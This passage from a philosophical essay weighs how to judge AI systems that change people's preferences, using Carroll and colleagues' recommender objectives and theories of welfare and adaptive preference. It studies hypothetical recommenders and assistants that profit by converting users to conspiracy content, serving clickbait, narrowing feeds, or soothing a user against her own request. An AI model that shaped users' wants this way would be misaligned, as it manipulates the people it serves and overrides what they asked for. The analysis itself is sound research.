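Suppose again that Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. In the model, he returns to his natural state after one step of being left alone, so the system scores the first step by his influenced preferences and every later step by his natural ones. Over three steps, it does best by showing him the content once and then stopping, for a total of +100 +10 +10 = +120. This avoids the lock-in only because the system fixed the baseline at the start. If it instead recalculates the baseline at every step from Bob's current state, it always scores the next step by his influenced preferences and keeps showing him the content forever.

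Derek is no better off. Left alone, he would stay ambitious and write nothing, so his baseline preferences are the same as his initial ones and the system still makes him a poet. In another case, a recommender can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. She rates clickbait more highly at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations. She would have kept her original tastes if she had seen only news, so the system keeps showing her clickbait to satisfy tastes she no longer has. In both cases, the system evaluates a person's life with it by the preferences that person would have had without it.

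The constrained objective is stricter. It scores each step by what the person wants at that step, but permits only policies $\pi$ that leave the whole baseline unchanged:

$$ P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Such a system can satisfy people's current preferences but cannot change what they later want. Carroll and colleagues work out what a system would do under each objective in five cases.

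| Case | Initial-reward | Natural-shifts | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Derek | Makes him a poet | Makes him a poet | Leaves him alone |
| The reader | Clickbait | Clickbait | Ordinary news |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| The man who drinks too little water | Makes him aim for three units | Makes him aim for three units | Leaves him alone |

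If ordinary news counts as the reader's default, the constrained system does nothing in all five cases. This is expected, because few useful actions leave a person's wants exactly as they would have been. A good recipe, for example, may give the reader a taste for lentils. The constraint rules out welcome changes along with unwelcome ones, and a developer who met it strictly might have little reason to build the system. Researchers have tried a milder approach in simulated recommenders, penalising departures from the baseline instead of forbidding them.

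Both repairs also remove any incentive to improve people's preferences beyond the baseline. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy habits of thought by himself, the natural-shifts objective gives a chatbot no credit for helping him do so, and the constrained objective forbids it to try. The baseline need not be good, either, because it is only what would have happened without the chatbot, which can include a deepening depression or the influence of a friend who sells supplements.

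### What "without the system" means

The baseline also assumes that a system can do nothing. A chatbot can perhaps stay silent, but a recommender has to put something at the top of the page. In the reader's case, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. One could equally choose a feed in date order, last year's version of the recommender or no feed at all. Each gives a different baseline and so a different answer about whether the system has influenced anyone.

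The comparison is harder to make when another system would have influenced Bob anyway. Suppose a rival would have converted him within the week if this recommender had left him alone. He is then a conspiracy theorist in the baseline too, and the natural-shifts objective treats his new tastes as the ones to satisfy. Two companies could each point to the other, and neither would count as having influenced him. The same difficulty arose with the drone that bombed a camp the rebels were about to attack, but here the baseline also supplies the preferences by which we judge the outcome.

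For someone who has used such systems since childhood, "without the system" could mean switching it off today. The baseline would then start from preferences the system has already shaped, and the comparison would leave out its earlier effects on her. It could also mean that she had never used one, but then she might have had different friends and work, and nobody knows what she would have wanted. A control group on a simpler feed could show how a system changes people on average over some months, but its members have also used such systems and live among people who still do. Bykvist's objection would still apply even if the estimate were perfect, because her life would be judged by the preferences of a woman who never existed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that where inaction is especially hard to define, developers should be all the more cautious about influence. That is sensible advice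 for someone deciding what to build, but it doesn't settle whether she is worse off.

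## Judging by the preferences held after the influence

The after-standard gives sensible answers in two cases where the before-standard did not. Derek's hatred of being a poet counts fully against keeping him one, and if Alice has lived contentedly by her new preferences for thirty years, her old instruction no longer makes her life a bad one. Bob's case is harder for the after-standard, because a recommender can change his preferences and then satisfy them. How serious this problem is depends on why the later preferences should have any authority.

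### Knowing a life from the inside

The later self is the one who has to live the life. If she likes it, it seems odd to let an earlier self who dreaded it overrule her. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar motive for satisfying people's preferences moment by moment, which is that whoever experiences a moment should be the one to rate it.

The later self may also know more. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul on two ways an experience can change someone. It transforms her epistemically if it teaches her something she could not have learned without it, and personally if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative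 Experience*, point out that people who face such a change cannot fully anticipate what they will care about afterwards. An earlier verdict is therefore partly a guess. Hearing parents, for instance, may struggle to imagine what a deaf child will come to value in Deaf culture. Alice's horror at a life of guilt-free fast food might have been a similarly bad guess.

But the two kinds of transformation do not support the later self's judgment equally. If Alice has only learned what the life is like, she is judging it by her old preferences with better information. If her core preferences have also changed, she is judging it by a new standard, and the extra information does not show that this standard is the right one. The natural Bob objects to conspiracy content even in a future where Bob enjoys it, so Bob has not discovered that he liked it all along.

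The later self's knowledge is also one-sided. Alice now knows what it is like to eat badly without worrying, but she never found out what it would have been like to keep her resolution for ten years. When she says that her present life is better, she is still guessing about the life she is comparing it to.

Paul does not rely only on later approval either. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes a passage in which Paul finds value in discovering what it is like to live with one's choices and changed preferences, even when the choice has lowered one's well-being. That value may be a good reason to have a child or change careers, but it does not measure welfare, since Paul allows that welfare may have fallen.

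### The diagonal view

Bykvist's version of the after-standard avoids the one-sidedness. He asks each possible self only about the life she leads, then compares the answers.

One of his examples is a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer whichever she chooses. The following grid is one way to represent her attitudes, where $w_1$ is Oxford and $w_2$ is Sweden.

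| | Her life in $w_1$ | Her life in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in $w_1$ | **0** | −2 |
| Her attitudes in $w_2$ | 6 | **8** |

Her two rankings conflict, and they give no basis for choosing between them. Bykvist compares how she would feel about each life while leading it. In Oxford she would be neutral about her life (0), and in Sweden she would favour hers (8), so in his view the life in Sweden is better for her, whichever life she ends up leading. He ignores the −2 and the 6 because he thinks it does not matter how she would have felt about a life she never led.

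This comparison needs only the signs of the numbers, since favouring a life is plainly a better attitude to it than being neutral. If the Oxford entry were 5, applying the view would require judging that one possible self favours her life more strongly than another favours hers. Bykvist thinks such comparisons are commonplace, as when people say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests making them by comparing how strongly each self prefers her own life to something both selves feel indifferent about. Economists who want to use the strength of preferences across possible selves also need such comparisons, so he does not think they have an advantage over him here.

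The diagonal view can favor a choice that a person will regret, although it is easy to confuse with asking whether she is glad of her choice. Bykvist's other main example is a person who will regret either decision about marriage. If she stays single, she will dislike her life (−2) and feel neutral about the married one. If she marries, she will like her life (6) but think that staying single would have been even better (8). On the diagonal view, marrying is still better for her, by 6 to −2.

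A system can raise a number on the diagonal by improving the person's life or by making her easier to please. The view counts both as equally good for her, which is awkward when it is applied to influence. Bykvist accepts something close to this. He thinks a life that someone would love is better for her than one she would detest, even if her rankings are the same in each. This is hard to deny when the love arises in the ordinary way, but harder to accept when a company has produced it because contented users cancel less often.

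Bykvist also says his view does not deal with conflicts across time or the creation of new desires. Alice changes partway through her life, so applying the diagonal view to her requires deciding how much the months before the change should count.

### "As judged by themselves"

Governments and companies already use a test that sounds like the after-standard. A nudge changes how options are presented, for example by making one the default, without taking any away. Its defenders say that a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The legal scholar Sunstein (2017) defends this test in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* but admits that the phrase is ambiguous. Some people have clear preferences beforehand, and a nudge helps them get what they want, as a signpost does. Others have trouble with self-control, and a nudge helps them overcome it. In both cases, the person already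 wanted something before the nudge. But sometimes people would be content with the results of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself creates the preference that leads them to approve of it. In those cases, the test doesn't give a single answer.

*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan, Bronze, is cheap but covers less than Silver or Gold. Mary prefers Bronze and doesn't want to switch. If she would have liked Gold just as well had it been the default, her employer can't learn which default to set by asking whether she is satisfied.

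Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply this to transformative experiences. People may be happy with a life-changing decision either way, so the test is indeterminate for the decisions that matter most. Pettigrew, a philosopher who looks for an alternative test, gives a sharper version of their worry, in which the person judges the nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed her values. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct appeal to welfare might settle such cases, though they see serious questions about whether the different goods involved can be compared. On the diagonal view, the answer in Mary's case depends on which Mary favours her life more. This gives a definite answer wherever the strengths of favouring can be compared, but it does not address Pettigrew's version of the worry, because the nudge may have caused the favouring.

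Alice's case shows how easily the test's meaning can change. When she gives her instruction, she has a self-control problem and has asked for help, and "as judged by herself" means by the preferences she has then. After the assistant has soothed her, the same phrase refers to preferences the assistant produced. A developer could honestly report at both times that the product makes her better off as judged by herself.

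### The addictive drug

Later preferences can also mislead because there are so many of them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone who offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The person will give you an ample supply for life, so you need not worry about this. The injections bring no pleasure.

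Most people would refuse the drug. Yet a theory that adds up a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones, each weighted by its strength, implies that they should take it. If each morning's injection is worth 10 points and your wish not to become an addict is worth 1,000, the injections make up for the frustrated wish after a hundred days, and each later one adds to your total.

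Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. An addict can want the injection every morning and still prefer, considering her life as a whole, never to have started. On a global theory, the addiction therefore makes her life worse, and satisfying thousands of cravings does nothing to offset that.

Bykvist's grid contains only global attitudes, so the addict's craving would raise the number on the diagonal only if it made her favour her life as a whole. The first drug does not do this, but a second drug might make her sincerely approve of a life organised around the injections. Her global preferences would then count in the drug's favour. Alice's assistant is more like the second drug, since she endorses the influence and the life it led to. Judging by global rather than local preferences therefore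 protects people only when the influence has left their larger view of their lives intact, as addiction often does.

### Why foreseen gladness need not justify an act

People often decide what to do by asking how they will feel about it afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts with the choice between working on a paper tonight and going to a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and this seems a good reason to work. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which need not involve feeling happy.

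She then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to conceive a child. If the girl does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists, but it still seems clear that she should wait. A mother may know that things would have gone better if she had waited, and quite reasonably not wish her child away. So her gladness is not a mistake that better thinking would remove, unlike the gladness of someone on a drug that warps her perceptions while she ruins her life.

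The gladness would justify conceiving now only if something like this principle were true: if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something in future, and that you will be no worse placed to judge it, then you should prefer it now. A parallel principle for beliefs has some appeal. The truth that beliefs should match stays the same, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. But what it is reasonable to want changes, because it depends partly on whom one loves and who one has become. The mother's preference rests on her love for a particular child. The fourteen-year-old does not have that love yet, so it cannot justify the same preference in her now. She would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a child born later, so the same reasoning would imply both that she should conceive now and that she should not.

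On Harman's view, future gladness is at best a sign that an act is right. Someone who works on her paper, for example, will be glad she did because it really is the better choice. Gladness is an unreliable sign if it is unreasonable, if it comes from misleading evidence or attachment to someone, or if it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last could easily be true of Alice, who after some years may find her anxious, dieting self hard to recognise.

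A defender of the after-standard can object that Harman assumes a notion of what is better that does not depend on the later preferences. If welfare consists in satisfying those preferences, they determine what is better for the person and are not just a sign of it. Harman notes that her view differs from a desire-satisfaction theory on this point. Her argument therefore does not refute the after-standard as an account of how well someone's life is going. It does undermine a common use of the standard, in which someone about to influence a person predicts that the person will later approve and offers this as a justification.

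One of her examples might seem to count against the diagonal view too. A mother of four is barely coping, and knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, because prudence arouses weaker feelings than love. But it would be a mistake to choose the option that will leave her more glad. Bykvist can reply that he compares how much she would favour each life as a whole, and she might favour the more exhausting life less even though she could not bear the thought of not having had the child. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who measures welfare by how warmly people approve.

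Influence usually involves a second person, and justifying it by the preferences it produces looks worse in that case. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells the story of an old circus clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blesses his father for it. His father could perhaps have predicted this, but that would not have made the act permissible. Howard also discusses John Rawls's case of a psychiatrist whose treatment replaces a patient's philosophical belief with another. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

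Howard thinks Rawls is too quick to dismiss later approval here, because a treatment might leave the patient with values she can defend on other grounds, much as piano lessons do. Howard proposes that before using a child's predicted approval as a justification, a parent should ask what the child would think under each alternative. The clown's father fails this test, because his son might have been just as glad to keep his legs. The recommender fails it too, because if it had left Bob alone, he would have been glad of that. But if we then decide between the two Bobs by how strongly each favours his own life, the converted Bob wins by +300 to +30 over three steps.

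### Later approval as a training target

A test that is only somewhat unreliable for judging an influence after the fact can be much worse as a goal for the system that exerts it. Carroll and colleagues describe two objectives that correspond to the after-standard. The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step, and the final-reward objective scores every step by those she holds at the end:

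$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad U_{\text{FR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect use the real-time objective, because they add up clicks or other engagement, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. This comparison treats a click as a rating, though a click is weaker evidence of what the user prefers.

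Bob's running total is an example of this objective. Over $H$ steps, converting him gives a total of $100H-200$ and leaving him alone gives $10H$, so converting him gives the higher total whenever $H$ is greater than two. As with the addictive drug, a long run of satisfied wants eventually outweighs a single objection at the start.

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. It covers models with a finite number of states and two possible sets of preferences, where some available action moves the person from the first set to the second for good and every action has a definite result. Let $\bar r_{\text{inf}}$ be the average reward per step that the system can earn after influencing her, by her new preferences, and $\bar r_{\text{nat}}$ the best average it can earn by her original preferences without ever influencing her. If

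$$\bar r_{\text{inf}}-\bar r_{\text{nat}}>\epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then over a long enough horizon every policy that is best by the real-time objective influences her. The cost of changing her is limited, while the benefit grows with every step.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, but his case shows how little the strength of the initial objection matters. Suppose the natural Bob scored his first exposure at −1,000,000 instead of −100. Converting him would still produce a higher total score from the 11,113th step onward, which a user who sees a hundred items a day reaches in under four months.

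The theorem establishes that the objective favours changing people whenever the changed person is easier to satisfy on average, whether she has learned to enjoy more or to expect less. It does not establish that the influence is bad, since a music teacher whose pupil comes to love practising meets the same condition. It also does not specify how long "long enough" is, or show that a real system would find such influence during training.

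A developer might respond by shortening the horizon, since a system optimizing the real-time objective doesn't influence Bob when the horizon is two steps or fewer. But clickbait pleases readers before it disappoints them, so a system that looks only one step ahead will show it. The later disappointment is a useful warning, but the system can use it only if the horizon is long enough to include it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

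Shortening the horizon does not help with final reward, which favours converting Bob from the first step because it leaves out his original objection. The argument for final reward is that people's judgments generally improve with time, so the last one should be the best. This is the argument from experience again, and it assumes that nobody has interfered with the person's judgment in the meantime. Final reward is also close to the diagonal view, since it scores each course of action by the preferences the person has afterwards.

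Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, because people rate an answer only after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. The comparison is loose because the raters are often paid annotators who judge an answer soon after reading it, and a flattering answer may mislead them about its quality without changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues also list this training under an objective that looks only one step ahead. A developer would come much closer to final reward by asking customers after six months whether they were glad to have their assistant, as Alice would say she was, and training the next version on the answers.

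### Attitudes that have to qualify first

Bykvist assumes that someone has already "laundered" the attitudes in his grid, leaving only rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic ones. By rational he means internally coherent, and the converted Bob can pass that test because he may rank his options consistently. Bob's wish to see more conspiracy content is also self-regarding, since it is about his own life. Only a lack of autonomy or authenticity could disqualify it, and judging that requires knowing how Bob came to have the wish. Bykvist does not say how to find this out, because his subject is what to do with the attitudes that pass.

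The after-standard therefore needs a separate test of how preferences were formed before it can judge manipulation. With such a test, the standard would no longer count Bob's conversion as a benefit, but it still could not count it as a harm. Excluding the convert's attitudes removes the only number on the diagonal for his life as a convert, leaving nothing to compare with the life he would have led.

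## Sour grapes and adaptive preferences: judging a preference by how it was formed

Few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. One way to be more selective is to count a preference only if the person came to hold it in an acceptable way. This would supply the test that Bykvist's view needs, since it could disqualify the converted Bob's taste for conspiracy content. It might also explain why someone would side with the natural Bob but with the energised Diana, although the two cases have the same numbers. Much of the philosophical work on such tests starts from the fable of the fox and the sour grapes.

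### The fox and the utilitarian

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He wants them but can't reach them, so he declares them too green. Elster (1983) quotes the poem in *Sour Grapes*, at the start of a chapter about the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian of this kind would find no loss of welfare, because the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

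Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation. Theories of collective decision-making usually leave it out. Social choice theory, for example, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. According to Elster (1986), it takes those preferences as given and assumes that the decision process doesn't affect them.

The fable doesn't distinguish a change of belief from a change of desire. The fox may have come to believe that ripe grapes are sour, a mistake that tasting one would correct, or it may simply have stopped wanting grapes, which involves no mistake about them. Alice's case had the same ambiguity, and in both cases the change of desire is the hard one to judge.

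### What sour grapes is not

Elster separates sour grapes from several other ways wants and options can come to match. One is learning, as when the fox has eaten the grapes before and disliked them. Elster suggests telling the two apart by changing the options again. If someone brings a ladder, a fox who has learned that he dislikes grapes will still ignore them, whereas a fox with adaptive preferences will probably start wanting them.

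The fox's wants change because his options are restricted. Precommitment reverses this causation, as when Ulysses restricts his options because of what he already wants. In character planning, a person who knows that some options are closed deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. Elster approves of this, or at least does not object to it on the same grounds. He adds that planners tend to find new merit in what they can have, while the fox disparages what he can't have, often more than his situation requires.

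In manipulation, someone else changes a person's preferences on purpose, whereas the fox in sour grapes does it to himself. Elster stresses this difference against writers who assume that the powerful are responsible whenever the powerless are content. Resignation among the poor may suit their rulers, but that doesn't show that the rulers produced it.

Elster also offers a test that does not require knowing what went on in the fox's head. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. If a villager says she prefers to stay in her village and could easily leave, we can rule out sour grapes. If the border is closed, we can't tell, because some people would prefer to stay even if it were open. The test can therefore rule out adaptation but can't establish it. It also doesn't rule out other causes, as Elster recognises. Bob is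 free to ignore conspiracy content and Alice is free to cook vegetables, so neither has sour grapes in the strict sense, but someone may still have manipulated them.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster explains what is wrong with the fox's preference by appealing to autonomy. A belief can be consistent with a person's other beliefs and still be groundless, so we also ask whether it is based on evidence. Elster proposes that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs. But he doesn't find a satisfactory definition of autonomy, and settles for treating autonomous desires as those that remain after we exclude the ones shaped by irrational mechanisms.

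Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. To know which mechanisms to remove, we have to know what is wrong with them, and the answer was supposed to be that they undermine autonomy. Definitions of manipulation in terms of harm are circular in much the same way.

The difference also can't simply be that character planning is conscious and adaptation is not, because hunger and sleepiness arise without any conscious decision and don't threaten anyone's autonomy. Another proposal is that a preference is autonomous if the person's higher-order preferences support it. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. The proposal favours her wish to be obedient, the one we have most reason to suspect.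 That wish may even be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

On Colburn's own account, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be independent. Covert influence removes this independence. Colburn calls an influence covert if it could explain her preference only if it were hidden from her.

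He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience wants ice cream in the interval and assumes this is because ice cream is nice. If the manager told them about the advertisements, some might find other reasons to want ice cream and others might disown the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the advertisements alone would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held. Crisp thinks much ordinary advertising works similarly. A cosmetics brand may sell through an unconscious association with adventure, but a slogan telling adventurous people to use the make-up would only sound silly. The fox also fits the pattern, since he can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because they are too high to reach.

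We can apply this to Alice by asking whether the assistant's reassurance would still work if she learned why training had led the assistant to give it. If it would stop working, the influence was covert. But it might still work, as music can calm someone who put it on for that purpose. This is a question about psychology, and we can investigate it without first deciding whether her life is going well.

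Colburn still counts it as character planning when a person openly decides to have covert methods used on her. Someone who has tried and failed to change her tastes, for example, might ask an expert to change them without her noticing. A user who asked her assistant to make her enjoy running, by any trick, would be in this position. Alice would not, because she asked for nearly the opposite of what she got.

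Open influence can also be objectionable. Colburn claims that independence requires the absence of covert influence, but he doesn't claim that this is enough. For example, a person may know exactly how an app keeps her scrolling and still find that her tastes have changed.

### Contentment under deprivation

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that welfare should not be measured by satisfaction at all, because people adapt their desires to their circumstances. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small comforts. A government that judged need by satisfaction would conclude that they needed less help than richer people who were disappointed because they wanted more.

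Sen's best-known evidence includes a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in that society, but hardly any of them rated their health as ill or indifferent, while nearly half of the widowers did. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as bad and possible to change.

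These cases show that contentment is a poor guide to people's circumstances, but they are weaker evidence about people's preferences. A widow who calls her health good may want to be healthy as much as anyone but have a low standard for good health. The women in Andhra Pradesh may always have preferred clean water but seen no point in asking for it. In that case, their beliefs about what was normal or possible might have changed rather than their preferences, and we could judge their old situation by preferences they had all along. The argument against preference-based welfare depends on there being people who know what they are missing and still don't want it. Such people surely exist, but we can't identify them from a satisfaction survey.

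Even where preferences have adapted, Colburn's test may not capture what troubles Sen and Nussbaum. A woman might understand that her society will never let her study, and deliberately train herself to stop wanting to because the want only makes her unhappy. Nothing about this would be hidden from her. David Zimmerman worries that Elster cannot distinguish such self-abnegation from healthy character planning. Colburn's reply, that planning can support autonomy but need not, only partly answers him. The woman has arguably decided for herself, within cruel limits. If her contentment still seems a bad reason to deny her an education, that must be because of either the limits themselves or the value of what she has given up.

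### Adaptations worth having

Nearly everyone adapts their preferences to their circumstances. A dancer whose injury ends her career may come to love teaching, though she wouldn't have if she could still dance. It would be strange to say that her happiness as a teacher doesn't count. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, namely those the person endorses. Tore Sandven argued earlier, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), that people can adjust their desires to what they can achieve and still be autonomous and rational.

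Bruckner's criterion works well for the dancer. It helps much less with Friedman's obedient wife, who endorses her obedience, or with Alice, whose endorsement came from the same process as her new wants. An influence that also shapes what a person endorses can pass any test that relies on their endorsement alone.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a different difficulty in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that they are content to be disabled and would not choose otherwise. Others often discount this as adaptation to bad luck, but this assumes that disability is bad luck, and what disabled people say about their lives is some of the best evidence on whether it is. Adaptation alone is not a reason to doubt what someone says, since people also adapt to their height and their native country and no one doubts their word.

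Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues more generally that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic. His argument seems right about the dancer and the fox, whose preferences adapted in much the same sense. Something else has to distinguish them, such as the fox's self-deception or the worth of what each ended up wanting.

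In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader judges a preference by its worth. She counts it as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and if we can expect the person to give it up under better conditions and on reflection. She resists the idea that deprived people lack autonomy. A woman who gives most of the food to her sons may be bargaining for her own security, since they will one day support her. Her choice is bad for her health, but it may be a reasonable response to terrible options, and calling her non-autonomous would be insulting and false.

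Khader's account handles the dancer's case easily, because teaching doesn't threaten flourishing. But the judgment no longer depends mainly on how the preference was formed. One must also know what flourishing requires, which might mean listing what people should be able to do, as in the capability lists inspired by Sen's and Nussbaum's work. The threshold is also low, because the account concerns basic flourishing. Alice's diet might eventually fall below it, but a user who has lost her taste for long articles almost certainly doesn't.

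### Good now, bad beforehand

Someone may still want to say both that the later Alice is doing well and that the earlier Alice had every reason to avoid becoming her. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that this is coherent, because the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. After a transformative experience, what a person now wants may be better for her than the alternatives, even if, from her earlier standpoint, a different transformation might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

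Instead of leaving Alice anxious about food or soothing her, her assistant could perhaps have transformed her in a different way, by helping her enjoy cooking, which would have left her content and healthy. We could therefore accept that taking away her fast food today would make her worse off and still say that soothing her was a poor option when she first asked for help. Terlazzo's view doesn't combine these two judgments into a single verdict on whether the influence harmed her. However, the judgment about her options when she first asked is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to build the assistant.

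### A feed that narrows

Suppose a user's feed mixes football, cookery and long documentaries. The recommender's training rewards watch time, and football clips hold her attention longest, so the recommender gradually shows her little else. A year later she wants only football clips and rates the feed highly.

She is like the fox in one important respect. Her wants have come to fit a restricted menu, so her satisfaction can't show that the menu was good. If the company cited her ratings as proof that she had lost nothing, it would be arguing like the utilitarian who keeps the fox from the grapes.

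But the fox can see the grapes, and he changes his mind because he believes he cannot have them. This user has no such belief about documentaries and may have stopped thinking about them altogether. She could find one with a ten-second search, so by Elster's test of freedom, her want does not count as shaped by necessity, at least if she still knows that documentaries are available. In a sense she is worse off than the fox, who could change his mind again if the grapes came within reach. She may never learn what the feed left out, which would leave her with nothing to compare to what it shows her.

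Unlike the fox's change, hers also makes money for someone. This brings her case closer to manipulation, but Elster reserves that term for deliberate influence, and the engineers may not have intended to narrow anyone's tastes. The profit doesn't by itself make her worse off, since a publisher also profits when a good novel gives someone a love of reading. But the profit does explain why her tastes moved towards whatever holds her attention, and it gives the company little reason to find out what she lost.

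Colburn's test is surprisingly mild here. Many people like the food they grew up with because they grew up with it, and this explanation can remain true even when they know it. Likewise, the user might say she likes football clips because she has been watching them all year. The influence is not covert unless the process depends on her not understanding how the recommender picks clips. A year of narrowing can therefore pass the test, even though a single hidden frame of ice cream fails it.

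One could look at the user's options instead of her psychology. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places requirements on the options available to a person, not on which one she ends up preferring. This avoids telling the user that something is wrong with liking football. These requirements are also separate from self-government, which does not guarantee a greater range of options (*Personal Autonomy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). But every feed leaves out nearly everything, and the user can still go elsewhere on the internet. Anyone who says that missing documentaries matter more than a missing thousandth football channel has to judge which options are worth having.

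The company could also apply Elster's test for learned preferences by widening the feed for a few weeks. If her interest in documentaries came back, she had probably lost it because of what the feed offered. If it didn't, she might have discovered that she likes football best, or the year of short clips might have changed her so much that widening the feed no longer makes a difference. The experiment can detect shallow adaptation, but it can't distinguish the deepest changes from learning.

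### How the harm test turns into an autonomy test

Suppose philosophers agreed on a test of formation. To judge an influence, we would use the person's new preferences if they pass the test and otherwise fall back on the old ones, assuming that those pass:

$$
W=\begin{cases}
W_{\text{after}} & \text{if she acquired her new preferences acceptably,}\\
W_{\text{before}} & \text{if she did not.}
\end{cases}
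$$

If the recommender's way of converting Bob fails the test, we judge by his natural preferences, and the conversion harmed him. If the trainer's nudges pass, we judge by Diana's energised preferences, and the nudges benefited her. With this rule, unlike one based only on the numbers, we can reach opposite verdicts in the two cases.

However, the difference between the verdicts comes entirely from the test of how a preference was formed. When the old and new preferences agree about an influence, how the new one was formed makes no difference to the verdict. When they disagree, as they do in all the hard cases, whether the influence harmed her depends on whether it respected her autonomy, so the judgment about harm adds nothing to the judgment about autonomy. Harm therefore can't also be what makes the influence manipulative, or the reasoning would be circular again.

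In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that she is authentically happy with it, and that her happiness is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. Her happiness is informed if learning more would not change her view of her life. The autonomy requirement excludes satisfaction that depends on indoctrination, manipulation or similar conditioning of the standards by which she judges her life. Sumner wants to answer worries like Sen's without telling people what they ought to value, so he treats what they say about their own lives as authoritative unless there is reason to doubt that it is authentic.

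In the hard version of Alice's case, she knows the health risks and no longer minds them. She may then fully meet the information requirement. If so, only the autonomy requirement can count against her satisfaction, and whether it does depends on how that requirement is defined.

Sumner's theory also leaves open how to judge a person's welfare when she doesn't meet its conditions. Under the theory, her satisfaction is then not a sign of welfare, but it doesn't follow that her life is going badly. Judging her welfare by her old preferences, or by those she would have formed without the manipulation, brings back the problems of the before-standard and its baseline.

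The combined test can give the wrong answer even with a good account of autonomy. In the earlier example, a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner she wanted to go back to. Her new preference fails the test of formation, so we judge by the old one and conclude that her friend harmed her. Most people would say that what the friend did was questionable but good for her. The test can also miss a harm. Honest argument might persuade someone to give up a comfortable life for a cause that later turns out to be worthless. If she still wants to serve it and knows all the relevant facts, the test implies that the argument did her no harm.

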